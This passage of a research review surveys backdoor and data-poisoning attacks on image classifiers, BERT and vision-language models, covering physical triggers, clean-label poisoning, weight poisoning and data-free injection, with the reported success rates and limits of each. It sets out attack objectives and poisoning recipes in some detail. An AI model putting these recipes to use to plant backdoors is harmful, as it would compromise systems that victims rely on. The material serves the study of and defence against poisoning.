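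To plant an edge-case backdoor, the attacker collects natural images that are rare in the overall data and gives them a false label. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck". CIFAR-10 contains planes, but none from Southwest. In another experiment, the attacker labelled handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as "1". The attacker does not need to add a sticker at attack time, because the model misclassifies the rare images themselves.

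Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues define such images as those with a probability of at most p under the normal data, where p is small but greater than zero. They exclude impossible images because those are easier to detect. Part of their theory explains why rare images help the attacker. Changing a model's output for some images while preserving it for others requires a larger change to the weights when the two groups are close together. Images far from the clean data therefore allow a smaller change, at least in the construction they analyse.

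The backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious, although an attacker who could alter only the data was less successful against some defences. Training on the rare images alone gave weak results, so the attacker had to mix them with ordinary, correctly labelled images and carefully tune the poisoned share of its data. The backdoor also weakened when honest users had some of the same rare images with correct labels. It was still fairly strong when they held half of those images, but weaker when they held 90%.

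These results do not contradict those of Li and colleagues, because the two kinds of attack need the poisoned images to match different things. The edge-case attacker's poisoned images differ from the victim's clean images but match the attack-time inputs. The contributor's poisoned phone photographs match neither. The contributor could copy the edge-case attack only by making the car's camera capture phone-like images, or by choosing a rare feature of the sign itself that both cameras record.

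### Clean images that strengthen poisoned ones

The linear example predicts that clean images with the attacker's look will strengthen a sticker backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found an effect of this kind in several experiments, including one with images. In that one, they took a small network that could already recognise handwritten digits and trained it further on a mix of poisoned and clean images. The 500 poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label "7". The 2,000 clean images were of 5, 6, 8 and 9, with no clean examples of 0 to 4.

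The backdoor worked almost every time on new digits from 0 to 4. On 5, 6, 8 and 9, which the attacker had never poisoned, the patch made the model answer "7" only 9.8% of the time. Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, and the rate on the other digits rose to 60.5%. When they instead added the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the rate fell to 6.2%. The increase therefore depended on the clean images showing the same digits as the poisoned ones, not just on the amount of clean data.

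This was in effect a class-constrained attack, since the poisoned images covered some classes and the test used others. Without clean examples of 0 to 4, the network could learn to predict the label "7" from the digits' own shapes. The clean examples ruled that out, leaving the patch as the feature that predicted the label. But the rate of 60.5% is still far below the complete recovery that the linear example predicts, which is another sign that networks learn combinations of trigger and content.

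Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has one feature for the shared content of the poisoned examples and one for the trigger. The share of the unwanted behaviour that the trigger alone produces is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how hard it is for the model to put weight on the shared content, and c measures the same for the trigger. With many poisoned examples and no clean ones, L approaches a/(a + c). If c/a = s², this equals 1/(1 + s²), the trigger's share in the linear example, so the two models describe the same competition between features.

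With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, q is 0 and adding more of them does not change L.

Most of their experiments used language models, where the effect could be even larger. In one, a model that had been told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered Michael's other questions in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time. Replacing the added lists with general instructions and answers reduced the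 rate to zero.

When there were too few poisoned examples, the model did not learn the backdoor, however much clean data the researchers added. One of the two language models learned it without clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned examples, which the regression model does not explain. The image experiment used a small network and simple digits, and its images differed by class instead of by camera, so the size of the effect for road signs is unknown.

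The experiments suggest that a victim's clean images can weaken some backdoors and strengthen others. If the trigger is a Southwest plane, correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes weaken the attack. Correctly labelled phone photographs of road signs would probably strengthen an attack that uses a sticker as the trigger and whose poisoned images only happen to be phone photographs. Researchers who test poisoned images from a different source should therefore report whether the victim's clean data include images from that source, since the same 500 poisoned images could fail in one training set and succeed in another.

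## Triggers seen through a camera

In most of the experiments so far, software pasted exactly the same trigger pixels into the poisoned images and the attack-time inputs. On a real road, the attacker can only put a sticker on a sign, which the car's camera then captures. In the camera's image, the sticker may be larger or smaller, tilted, shaded or blurred, so it rarely matches the copy in the training data exactly.

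When a camera captures the trigger at attack time, the model has to recognise the trigger as it appears in the camera's image. This problem is separate from the attacker's lack of the victim's data. Even an attacker with the carmaker's entire training set needs a sticker that the model will recognise through the camera, while one who can edit the car's image files avoids the problem, however poor their pictures of stop signs are. The phone photographs in the 2019 tests showed clean stop signs, so they affected what the attacker knew about the target class and not how the trigger looked to the model.

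### Glasses on real faces

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, tested photographed triggers in 2017. The attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for a person the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its training data. To simulate this, the paper split about 600,000 YouTube frames of 1,283 people into separate parts for training, poisoning and testing. The attacker never saw a training image but had other images from the same source, so the poisoned images closely matched the victim's data. With glasses pasted on by software, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%.

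Chen and colleagues photographed five friends in real sunglasses and real reading glasses, from five angles in each pair. When they tested one friend, the poisoned images were the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 video frames with a faint copy of the glasses pasted in. With sunglasses, every photograph of two friends fooled the model after 40 poisoned images, but the same wasn't true of the other three, even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well, although with 80 poisoned images at least one photograph of each friend fooled the model. Each friend's success rate depends on only five photographs, so these results show that the attack can work but not how often it would.

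Chen and colleagues found that this attack needed both real photographs and edited images among the poisoned data. A likely reason is that the photographs showed the glasses as they appear on camera, but on only four faces, while the edited images showed them on many.

### Moving the trigger by a few pixels

In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021), Yiming Li, Tongqing Zhai and colleagues measured how much a pasted trigger can change before it stops working. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with a 3 × 3 pixel black and grey square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at attack time, at most about a tenth of the image's width, lowered the success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

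To fix this, they randomly flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images during training. They then shrank the test images by four pixels and placed them at random positions in the frame. The ordinary backdoor in one of the two networks succeeded on 1.6% of these images, while the backdoor trained on transformed images succeeded on all of them. They also printed some triggered images and photographed the prints from near and far. The model trained on transformed images gave every photograph the target label, while the ordinary backdoor failed. The photograph test was small, and because the trigger was part of a flat print, it could not move or tilt separately from the rest of the picture.

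The linear example for varied poisoned photographs also explains why this remedy works, if we replace the different kinds of photograph with different views of a sticker. The more views the model trains on, the more it relies on what they have in common.

Yiming Li and colleagues randomly chose a new transformation each time the model trained on a poisoned image. A contributor who only supplies images can't do that, but could submit several transformed copies of each one. The victim may also unintentionally help the attacker by transforming the poisoned images, since many developers randomly flip, rotate and shift their training images to make a model more robust.

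*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. Its trigger is a mug, photographed from many angles and pasted into training images at different sizes and positions. A conventional pasted trigger succeeded 94.4% of the time at the position used in training, but only 20.5% on average across the whole image. The mug's rates were 94.2% and 91.4%. Liu and colleagues call the attack practical, but their attacker controls all of the training and poisons 30% or 70% of the images. In these tests, software also pasted the mug into the images given to the trained detector, so the results cover changes of angle, size and position but not of lighting or camera.

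### Ten volunteers and seven objects

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2021) put photographs of real objects into the training set. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with one model of phone. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the photographs and one of seven objects in the rest: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined or a filled-in temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

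The attack used the *BadNets* method with false labels. The victim retrained the last two layers of a face-recognition teacher model, randomly flipping, rotating and shifting all training images. The table gives the attack success rate for three teacher architectures when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, with clean accuracy in brackets. A clean model would have an attack success rate of about 10%, because the test includes photographs of the target person.

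| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

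Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers. With the dots and tattoos, clean accuracy fell from 99% or 100% to between 90% and 93% on two of the architectures. Wenger and colleagues describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, but an attentive victim might notice this drop.

The test photographs varied in angle, light and background, but they were selected at random from the same collection as the poisoned ones, so the phone model, people and objects were the same in training and testing. Wenger and colleagues imitated worse cameras by blurring the test photographs, compressing them or adding noise. Sunglasses and the bandana still worked as triggers when the image quality was poor enough to visibly reduce clean accuracy. With some smaller objects, the attack's success rate fell along with clean accuracy.

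In another experiment, the attacker contributed photographs of only ten people to a training set that also contained 65 public figures from PubFig. The target was one of the public figures, so the attacker supplied no genuine pictures of the target class. Sunglasses still succeeded every time and the bandana 98% of the time, but success fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape.

A smaller test used everyday objects such as backpacks and mugs, with a smiling-face sticker as the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time once a tenth of the training images were poisoned. According to the paper's longer preprint (2020), the clean images came from ImageNet, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. The poisoned images and the attack-time inputs therefore had a similar overall look in addition to the sticker, and a model that learned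 only that look could have scored just as well. Testing the model on photographs of the same objects without stickers would have shown whether the sticker was responsible. The face experiments don't have this problem, because the clean photographs of the volunteers were taken with the same phone model.

### Why earrings failed

The earrings seem to have done poorly because of their position rather than their size, since the tattoos were about as small and worked better. Wenger and colleagues looked at which parts of the image most influenced a model with an earring backdoor, and found that these were still mostly on the face. They then used software to move the triggers. On VGG16, moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised their success rate from 69% to 99%, while moving the other triggers to the neck lowered the sunglasses' rate from 99% to 81% and the bandana's from 98% to 72%.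 The victim had kept most of the layers of a teacher model trained to recognise faces, and those layers had probably learned to ignore whatever lies beside a face. If road-sign models behave similarly, a sticker on a sign should work better than one on its pole.

The preprint's DenseNet results are an apparent exception. Triggers off the face succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 63% to 82%. Wenger and colleagues think the models learned to associate facial features in the poisoned photographs with the target label, and so gave that label to many clean faces too. This resembles the entanglement of triggers and runways in the aerial photographs. A high success rate is weak evidence that a trigger works if the model often predicts the target label without it.

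### Objects that resemble the trigger

A model that tolerates changes in a trigger may also respond to other objects. According to the same preprint, more than half of 26 everyday accessories, including headbands and hats, activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. These accidental activations could alert the victim. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, since only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

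The reason was that three of the volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean training data. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The correctly labelled photographs of eyeglasses had apparently taught the models to distinguish the trigger. An attacker who can't see the victim's data can't know whether it contains such examples, but they can add their own. When the trigger was a bandana, adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced accidental activations but didn't eliminate them.

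### Real triggers that never enter the training set

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) describes an attack that puts neither false labels nor the trigger in the training set. For example, an employee might want a face-recognition system to identify him as the CEO when he wears sunglasses. He is the source class, the only class whose triggered images the model has to misclassify for the attack to work. Photographs of employees in sunglasses labelled with the CEO's name would look suspicious to anyone who checked the training set, so the attacker instead adds faint noise to a few correctly labelled pictures of the CEO. Training on these pictures changes the model much as mislabelled photographs of the employee in sunglasses would.

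The attacker needs the victim's training data, permission to alter some images of the target class, knowledge of the model's architecture, and photographs of the source class with the trigger. Dao and colleagues tried three ways of computing the noise:

- Parameter matching chooses noise so that one training step on the poisoned images moves the model's weights to where several steps on the mislabelled trigger photographs would take them.
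- Gradient matching minimises 1 − cos(g_P, g_S), where g_P is the direction in which the poisoned images push the weights, and g_S is the direction in which the mislabelled photographs push them.
- Feature matching minimises the squared distance between the average features of the poisoned images and those of the trigger photographs.

To test these methods, they photographed ten volunteers with seven facial accessories and combined the clean photographs with pictures of 90 people from PubFig. They also photographed cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book and added these photographs to a public collection of 45 other mammals. The two datasets contain 9,790 face photographs and 1,406 cat photographs with triggers.

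The table gives attack success rates with 26 to 30 poisoned images, less than 0.3% of the training set. For comparison, two dirty-label attacks used mislabelled images of the source class, one with a digital copy of the trigger pasted in and the other with the real object in the photograph.

| Trigger | Layers the victim retrained | Pasted copy, false label | Real object, false label | Parameter matching | Gradient matching | Feature matching |
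|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Last | 72.7% | 99.3% | 88.6% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Sunglasses | All | 17.3% | 99.5% | 65.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Fake beard | Last | 85.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Fake beard | All | 59.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | Last | 72.6% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Tennis ball | All | 26.6% | 73.0% | 26.9% | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| Phone | Last | 35.0% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
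| Phone | All | 1.2% | 56.4% | 2.2% | 61.5% | 32.2% |

The pasted copies did worse than photographs of the real object in every row, by 14 to 82 points. Wenger and colleagues, however, found that models trained on images with pasted sunglasses or bandanas responded about as well to the real objects as to pasted ones. But their attacker could poison up to 40% of the training images, and their victim retrained only two layers. In the table, too, pasted copies worked much better when the victim retrained only the last layer. If the frozen layers already compute similar features for real and pasted sunglasses, they would help a backdoor carry over from one to the other. A network whose layers are all retrained can more easily memorise the exact pixels of the copy.

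Gradient matching was the most reliable of the three clean-label methods. Dao and colleagues stress that it beat the mislabelled photographs on the animal images, but with the tennis ball and full retraining its advantage was only 2.3 points, less than the variation between runs. The clean-label attacker could also use more trigger photographs. The noise drew on half of them, or about 230 per object if the three objects had equal shares, while the dirty-label attacker could insert only about 30.

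The evaluation then included all the trigger photographs, even the half used to shape the noise. If the attack worked on every photograph in that half, a reported rate of r would mean a rate of 2r − 1 on new photographs. The rate on new photographs could therefore be as low as 23% for the phone (reported as 61.5%), about 51% for the tennis ball (75.3%) and 98.2% for sunglasses (99.1%).

Each trigger also had only one pair of source and target classes, and the choice of pair can greatly affect the attack's success rate. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier form of feature matching with sunglasses on five pairs of people. With the same number of poisoned images and the same limit on the noise, it succeeded 86.9% of the time for one pair and never for another. For the first pair, the model classified 26.2% of the photographs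 with sunglasses as the target even when the attacker had added no trigger images. The researchers suspect that the target person wore similar eyeglasses in the training photographs.

### Practical in its trigger, ideal in its data

The trigger in these clean-label attacks is practical in that it is an ordinary object in front of a camera, it varies in position and light, and nobody edits the image at attack time. The attacker's data, however, are ideal. The attacker alters target images within the victim's own training set, and the trigger photographs come from the same collection as the attack-time inputs.

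Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy than others. An employee can easily photograph himself in sunglasses, but he would rarely have access to the company's whole training set. The attack also depends on knowing the victim's architecture. Noise computed for the tennis ball on a ResNet18 succeeded 81.5% of the time against another ResNet18, but at most 0.4% of the time against three other architectures. Computing the noise on all four architectures together raised the rates to between 37.2% and 93.7%, but this only shows that the attack works when the victim's architecture is among those the attacker used.

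The employee's photographs may still differ from those taken by the company's entrance camera. Feature matching depends on the average features of the trigger photographs, just as the latent backdoor depended on the average features of the target data. If his phone shifts that average away from what the entrance camera would produce, taking more photographs with the same phone won't correct the difference.

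### A different camera or place

The 2020 preprint by Wenger and colleagues includes one of the few direct tests of a new camera. They used an iPhone 11 to film some of their volunteers wearing the bandana in a place that did not appear in the training data, then extracted the faces from the video. The attack succeeded 95% of the time, close to the 98% or 99% on the original photographs. The people and the bandana were the same as before, and the preprint does not include the number of frames.

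*BadCLIP++* (2026) reports much larger losses for attacks on models that, like CLIP, learn from pictures and captions. Its physical test used printed stickers and two phone cameras, and varied the angle, distance and light. The success rate of the *BadNets* trigger fell from 97.0% in digital tests to 17.9% in the physical test, and that of an earlier attack, BadCLIP, fell from 98.8% to zero. The paper's own attack, which uses a small pattern in the style of a QR code, fell from 99.99% to 65.0%. Clean accuracy rose from about 59% to 75% between the two tests, which suggests that the physical test used easier images or classes, so the drops don't measure the effect of the cameras alone.

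The object-detector attack in *CIS-BA* (2025) uses the way objects interact in space as its trigger, so the trigger may depend less on how any one object looks. The attack succeeded almost every time in four videos with varied light, angle and distance, and about 5% less often in two videos with more extreme angles and longer distances.

The bandana model was trained on photographs of the real object, while the *BadNets* model in *BadCLIP++* was trained on pasted copies, so their different results fit Dao and colleagues' table. But the bandana attack also poisoned a far larger share of the training data, and a bandana covers more of the picture than a small sticker. To find out how much each factor matters, researchers could poison one model with pasted copies, one with photographs from the attacker's phone and one with photographs from the victim's camera, using the same number of images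 for each. They could then test all three on new pictures from the victim's camera.

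## Altering pre-trained models with data from elsewhere

The latent backdoor attack of 2019 altered a teacher model, but it affected victims only if they froze some layers. Later attacks targeted larger pre-trained models, and some of them work without frozen layers. The attacker needs data that ties the trigger to the chosen output while preserving the model's other abilities. Data from the wrong source can undermine either goal, and in several of these attacks it harmed the model's ordinary abilities more than it weakened the trigger.

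### Text classifiers with and without the victim's data

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) attacked BERT, a language model that developers adapt to tasks such as spam detection. In the ideal scenario, which they call "full data knowledge", the attacker has the dataset on which the victim will fine-tune BERT. In the practical scenario, which they call "domain shift", the attacker has only another dataset for a similar task. The triggers are rare strings, such as "cf" and "mn", inserted into a text. The victim retrains every layer on clean data, which could erase the backdoor.

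To prevent this, the attacker tries to predict the effect of the victim's training. Let L_P be a loss that is low when the trigger works, and L_V the victim's own loss. One small training step of size η by the victim changes L_P by about

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_V

where ∇ marks the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the victim's step weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore chooses weights θ that minimise

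L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_V(θ))

An attacker without the victim's data has to estimate ∇L_V from the other dataset.

In the full method, the attacker also replaces the numbers BERT uses to represent each trigger word with the average of those for ten words that indicate the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. Under domain shift, Kurita and colleagues favour frequent words because they are more likely to mean the same thing in reviews of films and of other products.

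The table compares the full method with plain poisoning, which only trains on triggered texts. Success rates cover only texts outside the target class. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other tasks. Macro F1 is the average across classes of a score that accounts for missed and false detections. In the last column, the victim used a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

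| Task | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning, success | Full method, success | Full method, clean score | Full method, success after harsher tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Victim's (SST-2) | 100% | 100% | 92.3 | 63.1% |
| Sentiment | IMDb | 14.5% | 100% | 92.2 | 52.8% |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 100% | 100% | 92.3 | 50.0% |
| Sentiment | Amazon | 100% | 100% | 92.4 | 55.8% |
| Toxicity | Victim's (OffensEval) | 99.2% | 100% | 79.3 | 100% |
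| Toxicity | Jigsaw | 74.2% | 96.7% | 80.7 | 81.7% |
| Toxicity | Twitter | 79.5% | 100% | 80.9 | 91.3% |
| Spam | Victim's (Enron) | 97.1% | 57.8% | 98.8 | not tested |
| Spam | Lingspam | 97.3% | 60.5% | 68.8 | not tested |

With the usual tuning, the source of the data doesn't seem to matter for the full method on sentiment, because the attack success rate is always 100%. With harsher tuning, using data from elsewhere lowers the rate by 7 to 13 points on sentiment and by 9 to 18 points on toxicity. The 100% rates hid the fact that the attack is less robust with such data, and the same may have happened in the road-sign tests of 2019.

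In spam detection, the trigger worked about as well with data from elsewhere as with the victim's, but the clean score fell from 98.8 to 68.8. A victim would notice that the filter worked badly and probably discard it. Plain poisoning left a clean score of only 41.0 even when the attacker had the victim's data, so its 97% success rate is of little use to an attacker.

Similarity of topic did not reliably predict which data would work. Plain poisoning failed with IMDb, even though IMDb and the victim's SST-2 both contain film reviews, but it succeeded with reviews from Yelp and Amazon.

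### The clean model as a substitute for its data

An attacker without a model's training data can still use the original model to work out how the altered copy should behave. Jia and colleagues did this to attack image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features without giving it a label. They trained the altered encoder to give triggered pictures features similar to those of the reference picture from the web, and to give clean auxiliary pictures the same features as the original encoder did. Matching the original encoder's features needs no labels. When they left this step out, the accuracy of the victim's classifier fell from 76.2% to 50.1%, and the attack failed because the classifier no longer recognised the reference picture.

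The choice of auxiliary pictures still mattered somewhat. In the test with food photographs, the attack's success rate fell most, by 13 points, when the victim's task was reading house numbers. This figure understates the loss because the target was the digit 1, the most common digit in that dataset, and a classifier built on a clean encoder already gave that label to 37.5% of triggered pictures. Correcting for this baseline, as with the iris results, gives success rates of about 97% and 76%, a loss of 21 points. The correction barely changes the smaller losses on road signs and everyday objects.

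Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, used pictures that had nothing to do with the model's task. "Data-free" here means without the original data, since the attacker still collects a substitute set. The victim uses the altered model as it is, without further training. The attacker minimises

Σₓ ℓ( F′(x), F(x) ) + λ Σₓ ℓ( F′(T(x)), t )

where F is the clean model, F′ the altered one, T adds the trigger and t is the target class. The first sum makes the two models agree on the substitute pictures, and the second plants the backdoor. After each round of training, the attacker measures both on the substitute pictures and adjusts λ to favour whichever is lagging.

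In one test, Lv and colleagues altered two models that classify pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using either ImageNet pictures or celebrity portraits as the attacker's data. With portraits, accuracy was 0.8 points lower for one model and 0.6 for the other, and attack success stayed above 99%. Ordinary poisoning with the same portraits also produced a trigger that worked at least 99.95% of the time, but accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as random guessing.

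*DBIA* (2021), an earlier attack on image transformers, faced the same problem and used a trigger designed to draw the network's attention away from the unrelated background. In a comparison by Lv and colleagues, DBIA succeeded 79.3% of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, while their own attack succeeded every time and lowered it by 0.4. An older alternative, the Trojaning Attack, reconstructed training pictures from the model. That took 5,000 minutes for a face-recognition model, whereas Lv and colleagues altered the same model in about 14 minutes using photographs of other people.

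With a large trigger, the attack using substitute data worked almost as well as *BadNets* with the original data, but with a small trigger it did much worse. The default trigger covered 6.25% of the picture. On CIFAR-10, with other kinds of small photographs as substitutes, it succeeded 99.7% of the time, against 99.9% for *BadNets*. With a square of 4 × 4 pixels, a quarter as large, the rates were 52.0% and 95.3%. Optimising the pattern in a trigger of this smaller size raised the rate with substitute data to 90.8%. The two attacks also trained the model differently, so the missing data may not account for the whole gap.

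An attacker without the victim's data would also have overestimated how well the small trigger works, because they could test it only on the substitute pictures. It worked on 74.2% of those, 22 points more than on the pictures the model was built to classify.

### Models that write captions

A vision-language model takes a picture, usually with some text, and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the picture. A backdoor in such a model doesn't need a target class, because the attacker can choose any words as the output. The attacker's pictures therefore don't have to show a target, as long as they carry the trigger and keep the model's captions accurate.

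*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses "practical scenario" to describe an attacker who has a finished model but only public data from elsewhere. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the attack in the same terms. "Practical" here refers to all the data with which the attacker retrains the model, whereas in 2019 it referred to pictures of the target.

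In one test, the victim's model is BLIP-2, fine-tuned to caption photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The attacker has 3,000 captioned pictures from another collection, Flickr8k. They copy each picture, add a 20 × 20 pixel patch of noise, and insert the words "bad model with backdoor injection" into the caption. After retraining on both versions, the model should insert those words whenever the patch appears and otherwise write normal captions.

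Lyu and colleagues again use the clean model as a guide, penalising differences between its outputs and the altered model's on clean pictures. When they added only this penalty to ordinary training, the backdoor's success rate was zero. They fixed this by shifting the balance between clean and triggered examples during training, much as Lv and colleagues had done. Another loss term keeps the rest of a triggered caption faithful to the picture.

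The table shows output quality on clean pictures, with the attack success rate in brackets. For captions, quality is the CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people. For questions, it is a score for correct answers.

| Victim's data | Attacker's data | Untouched model | Plain poisoning | Attack by Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k captions | COCO | 113.5 | 50.0 (99.9%) | 115.0 (99.9%) |
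| Flickr30K captions | COCO | 95.2 | 46.2 (100%) | 93.0 (99.7%) |
| COCO captions | Flickr8k | 134.7 | 120.4 (99.2%) | 135.1 (99.8%) |
| OK-VQA questions | VQAv2 | 45.0 | 37.4 (99.8%) | 39.4 (97.7%) |
| VQAv2 questions | OK-VQA | 66.1 | 57.4 (99.9%) | 60.9 (98.3%) |

Plain poisoning made the trigger work almost every time but damaged the model's ordinary output. On COCO, the model also wrote the attacker's words for 32.8% of clean pictures, which would quickly reveal the backdoor. The new method prevented nearly all the damage to captions, but question-answering scores still fell by more than five points.

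On Flickr8k, the clean CIDEr score rose from 110.3 with 1,000 foreign pairs to 115.0 with 3,000, then fell to 106.1 with 5,000, while attack success stayed at 99.9%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the model had begun to overfit the poisoned examples.

The paper doesn't show how much of the damage came from the mismatch, because it doesn't test an attacker with 3,000 pairs from the victim's own dataset. Retraining a finished model on a few thousand examples, half of them poisoned, might harm it wherever the examples came from. The mismatch was also mild. COCO's photographs come from Flickr, as do those in the two Flickr collections. Both question datasets use pictures from COCO, so they differ mainly in their questions and answers.

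### Repainted pictures and rewritten questions

In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) deliberately created larger differences. Their attacker supplies the examples for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests such as "Describe the picture". The user then shows the tuned model different kinds of pictures. The whole tuning set therefore differs from the attack-time inputs, whereas the contributor with phone photographs could add only a few foreign images to the victim's own.

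An image generator repainted the tuning pictures in two styles. The "Expressionism" version had vivid colours and simplified forms, and the "Realism" version had muted, cold colours and fine detail. Language models shortened or lengthened the questions in two more sets and the answers in another two. Only one part of the data changed in each set, so the losses are easier to attribute than in most earlier work.

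To measure the shift, Liang and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its text. They then compared the distribution of scores in each altered set with the original one by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = maxₓ | G₁(x) − G₂(x) |

where G₁(x) and G₂(x) are the shares of the two sets that score at most x. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Repainting the pictures produced the largest shift, rewriting the questions a moderate one and rewriting the answers very little. This measure captures only the fit between picture and text. Two collections from very different cameras could have the same distribution of scores if the captions suited both equally well.

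The main victim model was OpenFlamingo. The attacker poisoned 5% of the tuning examples so that the model would describe a banana whenever it saw the trigger. The paper's supplementary material gives success rates on ordinary COCO photographs for tuning sets with different shares of repainted pictures:

| Trigger | 20% Expressionism | 98% Expressionism | 100% Expressionism | 98% Realism | 100% Realism |
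|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch of noise | 99.5% | 87.6% | 7.7% | 44.5% | 14.3% |
| Noise blended over the whole picture | 99.5% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 90.5% | 76.7% | 51.5% | 66.9% | 1.0% |
| Slight warping | 83.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Pattern generated for each picture | 55.1% | 33.3% | 32.7% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Optimised patch plus trigger words | 1.2% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 39.9% |

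Only the blended noise trigger still worked after every change. Ziqiang Li and colleagues found the opposite with constrained data, where the patch held up better than a blended trigger. But their blended trigger was a picture, while this one was random noise, which resembles nothing in a photograph.

The last row is hard to explain by style, because the attack failed with few repainted pictures and worked with many. The results for that trigger may depend heavily on chance during training, so small differences elsewhere in the table are weak evidence.

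The small patch's success rate changed the most. It was 7.7% when every tuning picture was in the Expressionism style, but rose to 87.6% when 2% of the originals were left in the set. If the attacker poisoned both kinds of picture equally often, only one tuning example in a thousand was an ordinary photograph with the patch. A few pictures from the right source may therefore help an attacker much more than a larger number from elsewhere.

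The clean tuning pictures had the same painted style as the poisoned ones, so style could not predict "banana". The linear example for phone photographs therefore doesn't explain the failure. In that example, the phone look could take weight from the trigger because only the poisoned images had it. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model failed to separate the patch from the style around it. Their heat maps suggest that in ordinary photographs the model still attended somewhat to the patch, but more to the rest of the scene. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise the patch only against the surfaces that the image generator produces.

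Changes to the text reduced the attacks' success much less than changes to the pictures did. On Flickr30K, triggers made of unusual characters worked at least 99% of the time after the attacker's questions were made longer or shorter. A trigger that rewrote the question in the style of Shakespeare worked only 13% and 24% of the time. The warping trigger worked on 96% to 97% of pictures when the answers had changed, but on at most 0.5% when the pictures had changed.

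To summarise such losses, Liang and colleagues compare the success rate on the user's data, R_u, with the rate on the attacker's own data, R_a. Their measure amounts to

min( 1, R_u / R_a )

The paper prints the difference between the rates with the opposite sign, but most of its values fit the sign used here. The measure shows only how much of an attack carries over, not how well it worked to begin with, so the Shakespeare trigger scored 0.93 with shortened questions although it worked only 24% of the time.

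Liang and colleagues used these results to design a trigger of yellow ovals, placed where the picture most influences the model's answer. The trigger averaged 0.68 on this measure across three models and two styles, compared with 0.32 for the patch. The plain blended noise scored 0.99 but is easier to see.

Repainting changes an image more drastically than switching from a dashcam to a phone. A supplementary test with noise, motion blur, altered brightness and snow is closer to the differences between cameras. Under all four changes, the blended trigger succeeded at least 95% of the time, the generated pattern 22% to 24%, and the low-frequency pattern 3% to 50%. The test did not include the patch, which is the trigger most relevant to a sticker on a road sign.

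### Does broad pre-training make the source matter less?

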